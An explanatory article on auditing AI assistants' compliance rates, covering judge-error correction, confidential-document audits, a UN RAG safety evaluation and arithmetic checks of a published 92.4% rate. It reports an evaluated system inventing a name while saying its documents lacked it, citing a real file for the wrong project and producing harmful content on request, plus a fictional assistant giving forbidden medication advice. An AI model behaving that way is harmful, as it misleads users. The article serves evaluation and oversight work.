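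- Standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *a* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *b*] ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the observed violation rate among *n* answers, and *t* is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *s* comes from *a* audited violations, and the false-alarm rate *f* from *b* audited compliant answers.

For COPAL, with 8,100 verdicts and an audit of 200 answers (115 errors and 85 correct answers), the 95% interval around 43.8% runs from about 37% to 51%. An interval calculated without accounting for the judge's mistakes would run from 32% to 34%, entirely below that range. About 95% of the variance comes from the audit, so another 200 human verdicts would narrow the interval considerably, while marking another 8,000 answers with the same judge would barely change it.

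The problem is worse at the low rates that banks report. Suppose the judge flags 38 of 500 answers, or 7.6%, and the bank relies on an audit of the same size. The corrected rate is 4.5%, with a margin of 7.6 points either way. The lower end is below zero, which is impossible and a sign that the approximation is breaking down. Resampling the audit and the answers thousands of times gives a more sensible interval but adds no information. Four false alarms in 85 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 11%, and if the true rate is 7.6% or more, every flag could be a false alarm. If the judge had flagged only 3% of the answers, less than its estimated false-alarm rate, the corrected rate itself would have been negative.

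Auditing 1,000 compliant answers instead of 85 would cut the margin to about four points. There is a cheaper way, which is to choose the answers for human marking after the judge has finished. Suppose the judge has marked 5,000 answers and flagged 380 of them. The bank treats the flagged and unflagged answers as two strata and draws a random sample from each. People read 200 of the flagged answers and find 82 real violations, or 41%. They also read 400 of the unflagged ones and find six, or 1.5%. The violation rate is then

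- 0.076 × 41% + 0.924 × 1.5% = 4.5%

with a margin of about 1.3 points. The calculation doesn't depend on an earlier audit, so nothing has to carry over from one set of answers to another. Statisticians have a more general method for combining a few human labels with many machine ones, called prediction-powered inference, which also works for averages of graded scores.

The second term comes from the six missed violations among the unflagged answers. It accounts for almost a third of the total rate and most of the margin. A bank that had people read only the flagged answers would have reported 3.1%.

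The judge's contribution here is fairly modest. Without it, the same people could have read 600 answers drawn at random and got a margin of about 1.7 points, and they would have needed to read roughly 1,000 to match the combined method. A judge that missed fewer violations would save more reading. The judge also helps find violations to fix. The 200 answers it flagged contained 82 violations, while a random 200 would contain about nine.

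## Auditing a rate when the documents are confidential

Withholding documents can raise a compliance rate, just as dropping the questions about redacted values raised the bank's rate from 90% to 95.3%. If the assistant does worst on the chapters about fee waivers and complaints, and the bank withholds both as confidential, an outsider who repeats the test on the remaining chapters will get the inflated rate too.

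A bank may have a good reason to withhold a chapter on fee waivers, since customers could use it to negotiate. But outsiders can't tell whether the reason is legitimate or merely convenient for the bank. The bank picks the documents, redacts them and often writes the questions, and it may release only the compliance rate.

### What rests on the bank's word

An outsider who has only the percentage, or the percentage and a redacted manual, can't check:

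- whether the documents are genuine, or whether the bank wrote a simpler manual for the test than the one its staff follow
- whether they are current
- whether they are complete, or whether someone removed the hard sections
- whether the expected answers follow from the originals, since "yes, this gift needs approval" may depend on a limit that the bank has blacked out
- whether the bank ran the test once, or ran it five times and published the best result.

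Most of these can go wrong without anyone cheating. For example, a team may test an old manual because that was the copy on the shared drive.

The bank cannot reasonably be asked to publish everything, because the manual contains clients' names, fraud thresholds and other secrets. A full list of probes and failures would also show customers which tricks work and let a vendor train its next model on the test. Researchers face the same limits. *ComplianceNLP*, the study of a system that finds gaps between regulations and a firm's policies, relies on 423 test pairs from one financial institution. Data-use agreements prevent release of the pairs, so the system's developers are preparing a version with invented policies.

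### Six remedies and what they prove

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to the originals | The redactions are honest and the expected answers follow from the text | Documents the bank didn't show | Time of auditors and lawyers |
| An outside party redacts the manual or draws the sample | The bank didn't choose the easy parts | Anything missing from the list the party works from | Access to the manual or the logs |
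| Hashes published before the test | The files haven't changed since | Whether the files were genuine or complete | Almost nothing |
| Re-performance on a random subsample | The answers and verdicts are as reported | Whether the questions were fair | Some marking, and access to the system |
| Re-scoring stored answers with another judge | How far the rate depends on the judge | Whether the stored answers are real | Judge calls only |
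| A parallel test on public documents | How the system handles rules anyone can read | How it handles the confidential ones | A second test |

Supervised access usually means the auditor reads the originals on the bank's premises, takes no copies and publishes only a conclusion. It works much better if the auditor can search the bank's document system, because a folder the bank prepares contains only what the bank chose to include. To check that nothing is missing, the auditor can compare the test documents with a list the bank made for another purpose, such as the policy register it gives its board.

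An auditor can draw the sample without reading any documents. Suppose a bank numbers its 40,000 conversations from November and sends the auditor a hash of the list. The auditor then picks 200 of those numbers at random and sends them to the bank. Because the bank fixed the list first, it can't steer the sample toward easy conversations. It could still have left some conversations out, so the auditor should compare the total with an outside record, such as the model supplier's bill.

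Hashes are more useful if the bank makes one for each page, again with a secret random string, and publishes the list. The bank can later show the auditor a single page and its string, and the auditor can confirm that the page was in the original set without seeing the others. This doesn't prove that the manual is genuine, because the bank could have hashed a fake one.

Re-performance catches altered verdicts with fairly little work. If the bank has marked ten failures as passes, turning 180 compliant answers into 190, an auditor who re-marks 50 of the 200 answers at random has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. But the auditor needs the relevant rule without redactions to recognise an altered verdict. Asking the assistant the questions again is a separate check, and some answers will differ by chance.

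To allow re-scoring, a test has to save the complete judge prompt, the raw response, the judge's exact version and the version of the probe set for every verdict. Rhodes and Singer stored all of these, so they could add two more judges later. A judge prompt normally quotes the rule, so at the bank the second judge would have to run on a system that is allowed to hold the confidential text.

Results on a public corpus don't transfer exactly to a bank's confidential documents. The system in *ComplianceNLP* scored 87.7 on pairs from the institution it was built with and 84.1 on 87 pairs from a European bank, measured by F1, which penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. When the researchers altered the first institution's policies, the score fell by 3.2 points for moderate changes and 6.8 for aggressive ones. So if the audited bank's assistant gets 90% on its own manual and 86% on a public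 rulebook, the gap is no cause for alarm, but if it gets 95% and 70%, the bank should explain the difference.

A bank with a modest budget would probably get the most from combining three of these methods: publishing hashes before the test, letting the auditor draw the questions, and showing the auditor the original pages behind those questions. The auditor would see perhaps 40 pages of the manual instead of 600, and the bank wouldn't know in advance which 40.

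None of this helps much if the bank can choose a friendly auditor and withhold a bad result. The published rate should therefore come with a statement of who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped build the system, and whether the bank could change or block the report.

### The records an audit needs

The bank has to keep its records from the first day of testing, because it can't recover an answer that it didn't save. Besides the records of how it extracted its obligations, an audit needs:

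| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of every file the assistant could search | Whether sources were current, and what was missing |
| Redaction log, with the place, type and reason for each redaction and the questions it affects | Whether redactions cluster in the sections the assistant finds hard |
| Probes and expected answers, with dates | Whether the bank fixed them before it saw results |
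| Passages retrieved for each answer | Whether the search or the model caused a failure |
| Raw answers, before any cleaning | Whether cleaning changed the result |
| Judge prompts and raw verdicts | Whether the judge saw the right rule |
| Exact versions and settings of the models, instructions and filters | Whether the bank tested the system that customers use |
| Abandoned runs and excluded questions | Whether the bank picked its best result |

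Even people who know which records to keep sometimes fail to save them. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues built AuditKIT, a software library for keeping results comparable (*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, 2026). In one demonstration, they measured what share of its accuracy a model kept after parts of its network were removed. They saved the ratios (41%, 73% and 63%) but not the original model's scores. The original may have been close to guessing, so the ratios can no longer be interpreted. Raw answers matter too, because the marking method can change the score. In another demonstration, extracting the label from each answer before marking raised one model's accuracy from 58% to 91%, although its answers were the same.

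Saving the full trail from regulation to conclusion takes little computing time. In *ComplianceNLP*, it added about a third of a second to a process that takes 4.2 minutes per document.

### Stale, unauthorised and wrongly cited sources

If a customer asks on 3 November about a fund's charges, the assistant may quote the right line from a fee schedule that the bank replaced in October. A judge who compares the answer with the retrieved passage will pass this outdated answer because it is faithful to its source.

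To use AuditKIT, the user supplies a versioned snapshot of the documents, a record of what the assistant retrieved, and a file for each question with its date, the asker's access rights and the evidence a good answer needs. The software flags any retrieved document that a newer version had replaced by the date of the question. It also flags documents that the asker had no right to see, such as another client's file, and checks that cited passages exist and support the answer. Four further checks test whether the search found all the evidence needed, whether that evidence was still in the text finally given to the model, whether the numbers are right, and whether the assistant declined exactly those questions that the documents can't answer.

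These checks don't use a language model, so they give the same result every time and an auditor can rerun them easily. But their results are only as accurate as the labels. If the bank leaves October's fee schedule out of the snapshot, the old one will look current. There is little evidence yet of how well the checks work. Arora and colleagues demonstrate the date and access checks in one short code example with two documents, both of which pass, and none of their seven case studies uses them.

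The library's treatment of missing evidence is worth copying whatever software a bank uses. When a check lacks the information it needs, the library returns "unknown" instead of a pass or a failure, leaves unknowns out of the average and reports how many there were. If 150 answers rely on current documents, 10 on stale ones and 40 on undated ones, the reported rate is 150 of 160, or 93.8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The number of unknowns should appear next to the rate, because a bank that stopped dating its documents would never fail this check.

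AuditKIT also hashes each test's model, data, metrics and settings into what it calls a fingerprint. If two tests have different fingerprints, something changed between them, but Arora and colleagues point out that matching fingerprints don't guarantee identical results.

### Documents that the search missed

An answer can be accurate, current and well cited but still leave out something important because the search never found it. Checking for this directly would mean labelling every document relevant to each question, which nobody can do for a store of millions of passages.

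Researchers at JPMorgan Chase suggest looking for signs of missing documents instead. The method in *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) works as follows:

1. Run the system as usual and list the topics that its answer and retrieved documents cover.
2. Have a language model write five questions about relevant topics that are not on the list.
3. Put those questions to the same search component and collect up to 50 documents for each.
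4. Have a judge model decide whether each document adds a new topic, adds a new side of a known topic, repeats something, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
5. Add the new topics to the list and repeat, for at most three rounds by default.

If the bank's assistant explains a fund's annual fee, for example, an extra question about exit charges might turn up a page on early withdrawal.

To test the method, Joshi and colleagues hid known relevant passages from the first round of results, and the method found at least 98% of them again. They also had three annotators read 123 documents that the method found but three ordinary searches missed, even with 500 results each. By majority vote, 79% of the documents added relevant information to the original answer. For documents from live systems, the share was 74%.

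In two live systems with about 123 million and 70 million passages, more than three quarters of the topics on the final lists came from the extra rounds. That doesn't mean most answers were deficient, because a customer who asks about the annual fee may not want to hear about six related charges. The measure is better for comparing two versions of a search component than for setting a pass mark, and even in comparisons, small differences may be noise.

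An important limitation here is that the method finds only documents that are in the store. If the bank never loaded its complaints procedure, probing will not reveal the omission, and the auditor must go back to comparing lists of documents. The method can also miss exceptions. If the search finds only one of three exceptions to a fee rule, the topic may still count as covered. Joshi and colleagues recommend a finer measure where every instance matters, as it often does in compliance work.

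The median costs in the live systems were $1.68 and $1.79 per question, so auditing 200 questions would cost around $350. The probing must respect the original user's access rights, or the audit itself could leak documents. The annotators were the bank's own employees, which keeps the documents safe but means the audit isn't independent.

### A UN system tested on World Bank documents

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides technology services to UN bodies, built a RAG system that answers questions from World Bank reports, project documents and board minutes. It uses Apertus, a Swiss model that anyone can download. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system conducted before its public release.

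The researchers had far better access than a bank would normally give. They could question the complete system, search its whole document index, and replace its model with GPT-5 for comparison while keeping the same search component. The documents came from a public World Bank website, so nobody had to redact anything.

The evaluation is described as independent, but that is an overstatement. Three of its six authors work for UNICC, whose system it tests, and the other three are at EPFL, the Swiss university that developed Apertus with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is somewhat reassuring that the results are not flattering to either institution.

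Dandapani and colleagues tested whether the system would produce harmful content, decline questions that its documents can't answer, get facts right, and correct false claims in a question:

| Test | Questions | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced harmful content on request (HarmBench) | 320 | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Declined unrelated trivia | 200 | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Declined World Bank questions with no answer in the documents | 496 | 22.6% | 72.2% |
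| Answered correctly from one document | 189 | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Answered correctly, often by combining passages | 136 | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Corrected a false claim in the question | 110 | 7.3% | 18.2% |

The system should decline to answer in the second and third tests because UNICC's specification requires it to refuse questions outside its documents. When someone asked for the name of a character in a British sitcom, the Apertus system said that the documents didn't mention the name and then invented one, "Martin Plimpington". Its answer about a livestock project in Nigeria was more dangerous because it described a different project and cited a real file, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

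Many of the system's factual errors were real figures attached to the wrong item. Asked about climate funding for three African countries, it reported the amount approved for Comoros as Madagascar's, and the amount approved for Mozambique as Comoros's. Such errors barely affected an automatic similarity score. On the questions that often combined passages, the Apertus system scored 94.0% and the GPT-5 system 94.6%, although their rates of correct answers were 27 points apart.

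The last row makes both systems look a little worse than they are. The evaluation counts every response that doesn't correct the false claim as accepting it, even one that only says the system can't find the topic. Neither system showed a detectable difference in how often it corrected left-leaning and right-leaning wordings of the same false claims.

The harmful-content result shows why missing verdicts need their own label. The official HarmBench judge flagged seven of the Apertus system's 320 responses, which the evaluation reports as 2.19%. But 47.5% of the responses were too long for that judge to process, so the published figure in effect treats 152 unprocessed responses as safe. Among the about 168 responses it could process, the rate is 4.2%. A second judge that could process every response flagged 41, which is the 12.8% in the table. Of those 41, 31 were among the responses the first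 judge couldn't process. The abstract gives only the 2.19-point gap based on the first judge and omits the 12.5-point gap based on the second.

The rates of correct answers are also rough. Dandapani and colleagues compared their two judge models with one human annotator on 90 answers, and the judges agreed with the annotator only 54% and 59% of the time. Both judges put the GPT-5 system ahead, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The evaluation names one of the judges as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another, which makes the marking slightly harder for an outsider to repeat.

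Selection affected the questions too. When writing the 496 unanswerable questions, the team excluded 904 of the 1,628 documents, mainly minutes and committee papers, because these produced vague questions. The reason is sensible, but that test left out more than half the documents. Readers can take this into account because the team published the number, and a bank that withholds chapters of its manual could also publish how many it withheld.

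The tests used single questions, mostly in English. They left out longer conversations and documents with hidden malicious instructions.

### When a rate expires

Dandapani and colleagues write that their figures are valid only for the configuration they tested, and that any change to the model, the search or the safety filters requires rerunning the tests. The parts around a model can matter a lot. In their results, Apertus alone produced harmful content for 31.9% of HarmBench's direct requests, compared with between 4% and 13% for the complete system.

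A rate can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. *ComplianceNLP* reports that an amendment to the Basel III banking rules contained a kind of nested condition that was rare in the system's training data. The system's average confidence dropped to 0.62 on the affected documents, from 0.84 overall. An automatic alert detected the drop within six hours, and the team retrained the system within 48 hours. There were three such shifts in four months, and the developers expect to update the model every six to eight weeks. An annual audit of such a system would cover only one of the year's seven or more versions.

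The bank should therefore print an expiry rule next to the rate. A new model, new instructions or a new search component requires a full retest. If a single rule changes, the bank can usually retest only the obligations that depend on it. The document store changes constantly, so testing it on a fixed schedule makes more sense, with an extra test after any large addition or deletion. Rerunning the same probes after every change takes little work, but developers gradually learn to pass them, so the auditor should keep a second set that developers never see.

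### Fewer overrides, and perhaps more errors

Between audits, a bank can monitor figures its staff already produce, such as the override rate, which is the share of the system's outputs that a human reviewer rejects or changes. During the four-month trial in *ComplianceNLP*, analysts reviewed the system's output on 9,847 regulatory updates. Their monthly override rate fell from 11.4% to 9.1%, then 7.2%, then 6.1%.

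Recorded errors may have fallen by nearly half partly because the analysts were checking less. They fully re-verified 78% of the outputs in the first month and only 23% by the fourth.

The drop in checking could explain the whole drop in overrides. Suppose that 13.5% of outputs were wrong throughout, and that analysts caught every error when they fully re-verified an output but only 29% of errors when they didn't:

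| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs fully re-verified | 78% | 23% |
| Wrong outputs that analysts override | 11.4% | 6.1% |
| Wrong outputs that slip through | 2.1% | 7.4% |

In this made-up scenario, the override rates match the real ones exactly, but the system hasn't improved and more than three times as many errors get past the analysts. There are reasons to think the real system did improve. By the fourth month, analysts were concentrating on the most serious outputs, where checking does the most good. The bank's ordinary manual process also ran alongside the system, and the share of known gaps that the system caught rose from 94.1% to 97.3%. The developers add that the updates may have become easier or the analysts may have adapted.

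The manual process is a better check than the override rate, but it is imperfect. Over the four months, the system found 1,127 confirmed gaps and missed 47 that the manual process caught, which gives the published catch rate estimate of 96.0%. The manual process had not yet flagged 24 of the 1,127. If the two processes missed gaps independently, both would have missed only about one gap (24 × 47 ÷ 1,103). This estimate is optimistic because gaps in chains of amendments are hard for both people and software to find, and nearly half of the 47 were in such chains.

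To interpret the override rate, the bank needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. The institution in the trial planted errors in weekly exercises for its analysts, mainly as training, but the same exercises can measure this share. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, an override rate of 6.1% suggests that roughly 8.1% of outputs are wrong. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers don't override correct outputs.

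A customer chatbot usually has no reviewer to override it. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a customer who receives a confident forecast of a fund's returns has no reason to complain until the forecast fails, so the bank has to mark a random sample of conversations itself. The trial system's developers plan a similar check of a random 5% of low-severity outputs once analysts stop reviewing everything.

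## Checking a published rate: the case of 92.4%

Most people who read a compliance rate can't search the organisation's documents or rerun its test, but they can use the published text to rule out some explanations of the number. AstuteRAG-FQA, a system for answering financial questions, is a good case to practise on. Alam and colleagues described it in a journal article in October 2025 and reported a "Regulatory Compliance Rate" of 92.4%.

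### What the article contains

Alam and colleagues explain the result in two sentences. They tested the system against institutional benchmarks "using anonymized policies and redaction standards", and they take the 92.4% as confirmation that its retrieval filtering, redaction and regulatory tone all work. Elsewhere they report that compliance improved by 18% over baseline systems. Their only citation for the 92.4% is an encyclopedia entry, "Microdata Protection". Judging by its title, the entry is about keeping individual records private, so it probably doesn't contain a formula for this rate.

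They describe their accuracy results much more fully:

| Detail | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5,000, in four levels of difficulty | Not given |
| Who judged the answers | Three expert annotators | Not given |
| Agreement between judges | Kappa above 0.85 | Not given |
| Scoring method | Exact match for the two easier levels, a rubric for the others | Not given |
| Results by level | 97.2%, 89.1%, 83.4% and 79.6% | One overall figure |
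| Baseline score | 66.4% (F1) and 58.1% (exact match) | Not given, only the 18% gain |
| Confidence interval | Not given | Not given |

Alam and colleagues also don't name the policies or the redaction standard, or explain how they counted refusals. The footnote that describes the 5,000 questions and three annotators belongs to the accuracy results, so it's unclear whether they cover compliance too.

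The article doesn't identify the rulebook used in the compliance test. It mentions the GDPR, the Basel III capital rules and a collection of Brazilian banking regulations, and the anonymised policies could come from any institution. Alam and colleagues used the Brazilian collection to train the system and also tested the system on parts of it. If the compliance test drew on the same texts, the rate is probably lower for other rulebooks. Deußer and colleagues, who built a similar system, name both of their test sets, one from Abu Dhabi and one from Australia, so readers know which rules the questions came from.

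### One rate for several kinds of compliance

Retrieval filtering and redaction protect confidential data, so of the four meanings of compliance, they fall under data handling. Regulatory tone, which is about how an answer sounds, is closest to conduct, but not very close, since an assistant can forecast a fund's return in a sober tone.

Without a formula, nobody can tell how these parts combine. The 92.4% could be the share of answers that pass every check, or it could be the average of 99.0% for data protection and 85.8% for tone. The second would worry a compliance officer much more.

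A single rate also can't show that three separate features work. Alam and colleagues would have to measure compliance with and without each feature. They did something like this for accuracy, where better prompts raised the F1 score from 66.4% to 75.2% and sorting questions by difficulty raised it to 83.5%, but their table of these results does not include compliance.

The system also checks its own answers for possible breaches, partly by searching for set patterns of text. If the 92.4% is the share of answers that pass this check, it depends on the check as much as on the answers. A search for "guaranteed return" would miss an answer that tells a customer to expect about 6% a year, and removing that search would raise the rate. Alam and colleagues do not make clear whether they measured compliance this way.

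Someone who wants to know how often the system answers regulatory questions correctly should probably ignore the 92.4% and look at the accuracy results. Accuracy was 83.4% on questions at the third level of difficulty, such as whether a new derivatives product meets Basel III.

### What arithmetic can recover

If the rate is a plain share of answers that passed, some whole number divided by the sample size must round to 92.4%. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used the same idea to check averages in psychology papers. Of the 71 papers they could check, 36 contained at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size. They obtained the data behind nine papers and found at least one reporting error in each.

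Multiplying 300 by 0.924 tests whether a rate of 92.4% could come from 300 answers. The result is 277.2, and the nearest whole numbers, 277 and 278, give 92.3% and 92.7%. A vendor who claimed 92.4% on 300 answers would therefore have made a mistake or used a different formula.

The only sample sizes below 100 that can give 92.4% are 66, 79 and 92. Several common sizes cannot, including 100, 200, 300, 400 and 600, while 250, 500 and 1,000 can. Every size from 968 upwards can give 92.4%, so the check cannot detect a false rate from a test with 5,000 answers.

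scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to a software package that runs the test, includes a formula for how often the check can catch a mistake. For a percentage with one decimal place and fewer than 1,000 answers, it becomes:

- Share of percentages that *n* answers can't produce = (1,000 − *n*) ÷ 1,000

A random misprint in a rate from 100 answers would therefore stand out 90% of the time, compared with 75% for 250 answers.

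The possible sample sizes give very different margins of error, here calculated with the Wilson method:

| Compliant answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 61 of 66 | 92.4% | 83.5% to 96.7% |
| 231 of 250 | 92.4% | 88.4% to 95.1% |
| 4,620 of 5,000 | 92.4% | 91.6% to 93.1% |

A bank that needs at least 90% compliance could rely on the result from 5,000 answers but not on the other two. These intervals also assume a perfect judge, and correcting for a real judge's mistakes could move the rate by a few points either way.

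The 18% gain implies a baseline of 78.3% if it is relative (92.4 ÷ 1.18) and 74.4% if it is in percentage points. Percentage points are more likely, because Alam and colleagues use percentage signs for points elsewhere, such as when they describe the rise in F1 from 66.4% to 83.5% as "+17.1%". Both calculations assume that the 18% and the 92.4% come from the same test, which is uncertain. Alam and colleagues mention the 18% after describing tests on public datasets, but the 92.4% comes from the institutional policies.

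### Checking several figures together

Related figures are easier to check than a single rate because they have to be consistent with each other. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes free software for checking this consistency. In its example, a test with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases has three published scores, including an accuracy of 84.64%. Changing the accuracy to 84.74% makes it incompatible with the other two.

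The AstuteRAG-FQA article reports only one compliance rate, so that rate can't be checked against another. The accuracy figures can be compared. Weighting the four difficulty levels by their share of the questions gives an overall accuracy of 90.7%, while the article reports exact matches on 76.3%. Both can be right. The two easier levels contribute 66.0 points of exact matches, so the 76.3% requires exact matches on about 34% of the harder questions, which is plausible for long explanations that annotators marked with a rubric. The article also gives accuracy on the hardest level as 79.6% in the text and 79.8% in a chart, a difference of one answer in 500.

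The headline accuracy gain of 23% doesn't match the gain in either F1 score or exact matches. The F1 score rose by 17.1 points, or 25.8% in relative terms, and exact matches rose by 18.2 points, or 31.3%. The rise in exact matches rounds to 18, the size of the compliance gain. That is probably a coincidence, but a published compliance baseline would rule out a mix-up.

### When the arithmetic misleads

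The minimum of 66 applies only if each answer gets one pass-or-fail verdict. If three people judged each answer and the rate averages all their verdicts, 22 answers would be enough, since 22 × 3 is 66. If partly compliant answers get half marks, 33 would be enough. If the rate uses severity weights, readers can't work out the sample size unless the weights are public.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind. A critic found that several averages in a study of smell and sexual attraction were impossible if each participant had given one whole-number rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and with the right denominator some of the averages became possible. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask for the formula, but it doesn't prove that anyone invented the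 data.

### What the gaps do and don't prove

The missing details don't show that 92.4% is wrong. Alam and colleagues may have run a careful test and described it badly, which would not be unusual. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results from 5,816 AI models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. The standards are also new. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

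Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold some details. An institution may not want anyone to read its policies or even know that it took part. But publishing "231 of 250 answers complied, as judged by two compliance officers" would reveal nothing about the policies, and neither would publishing the formula, the baseline or the treatment of refusals.

Pollsters have long worked this way, keeping the names of the people they interview private but publishing their methods. *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), includes the dates of the interviews, the number completed and, for random samples, the sampling error. Pollsters also have to discuss whether the error accounts for weighting and for clusters of related respondents.

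*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), offers a way to handle details that really are too sensitive to publish. It proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party and prints that party's statement in the report. The standard also asks for a sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. The same approach should be possible for less sensitive material, such as a bank's policy on gifts.

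Even well-resourced developers omit the sample question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the standard and finds no sample question in any of the three.

### A form that a confidential institution could publish

The form below fits on one page and reveals no policy text. The hospital, its assistant and all the numbers are invented.

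| Item | Entry for Ashmere Hospital (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Claim | 93.0% of patients' conversations with the assistant complied with hospital policy |
| Meaning | Conduct, meaning what the assistant tells patients. This rate doesn't cover data handling |
| Formula | Conversations with no breach and no wrong refusal ÷ all sampled conversations. No weights or half marks |
| Rules | Two internal policies, in the versions in force from September to October 2026. Tested: 64 of 212 obligations. Of the rest, 145 bind staff or the hospital, and markers couldn't apply 3 consistently |
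| Redaction | Placeholders replaced patients' details. Markers read the policies in full, including 11 confidential obligations |
| Sampling frame | 18,400 conversations from 1 September to 31 October 2026, minus 400 (310 because patients opted out, 90 because redaction failed) |
| Result | 558 of 600 conversations drawn at random. 95% Wilson interval: 90.7% to 94.8% |
| By type | Permitted requests: 519 of 540 (96.1%). Prohibited requests: 39 of 60 (65.0%) |
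| Refusals | 48, of which 39 were correct and 9 were wrong |
| Markers | Two nurses, working separately, failed 46 and 42 conversations and agreed on 576 of 600 (kappa 0.71). A pharmacist settled the other 24 and failed 10 of them |
| Model judge | Used only for monthly monitoring. Caught 30 of the 42 failures and wrongly flagged 28 of the 558 compliant conversations |
| Earlier rate | 528 of 600 (88.0%) in March 2026, with the same rules and method. Gain: 5.0 percentage points |
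| Example of a failure | A patient asked whether to stop taking [MEDICINE] before an operation. The assistant said yes instead of referring the patient to the clinic |
| Outside check | An auditor paid by the hospital drew the sample, read all 64 obligations on site, re-marked 50 conversations and agreed on 49. The hospital could not edit the auditor's statement |
| Number of tests | One since March. The hospital discarded no results |
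| Version and expiry | Version 3.1 throughout. The rate expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions or search component changes |

The row on types of request is probably the most useful. In 60 conversations, patients asked for something the assistant must not provide, such as a change of dose, and it gave forbidden advice in 21 of them. The compliance rate for these conversations is therefore 65.0%, with an interval of 52.4% to 75.8%. Even the upper limit is far below the headline rate of 92.4%.

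Readers who would have counted refusals or excluded conversations differently can recalculate the rate. Leaving out all 48 refusals gives 519 of 552, or 94.0%, and counting them all as failures gives 86.5%. If all 400 excluded conversations broke a rule, the estimate for the whole period would fall to 91.0%.

The row on markers shows how much the rate depended on the pharmacist. The two nurses gave 88 fail marks in total and disagreed on 24 conversations, so they both failed the same 32. The rate would have been 94.7% if the pharmacist had passed all 24 disputed conversations, and 90.7% if the pharmacist had failed them all.

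This report gives counts for the model judge because an agreement rate would make it look better than it is. The judge agreed with the final human verdicts on 560 of 600 conversations, or 93.3%, but a judge that passed every conversation would have agreed on 93.0%. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend publishing the full table of hits and misses.

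Counts also make mistakes easier to spot. If the hospital had written that its judge caught 75% of the 42 failures, a reader could work out that this is impossible, because 31 failures would be 74% and 32 would be 76%.

A hospital that used a model judge to produce the rate itself would also need to report the judge's exact version and identify the instructions it received. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write up medical consultations. In that audit, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

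A completed form can still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Ashmere's form would look just as complete if its two policies were badly out of date, and only someone who had read them, such as the auditor, could tell.

A reader of the published article could complete the claim row for AstuteRAG-FQA but very little else. Alam and colleagues could probably fill in most of the other rows from their records without naming the institution whose policies they used.
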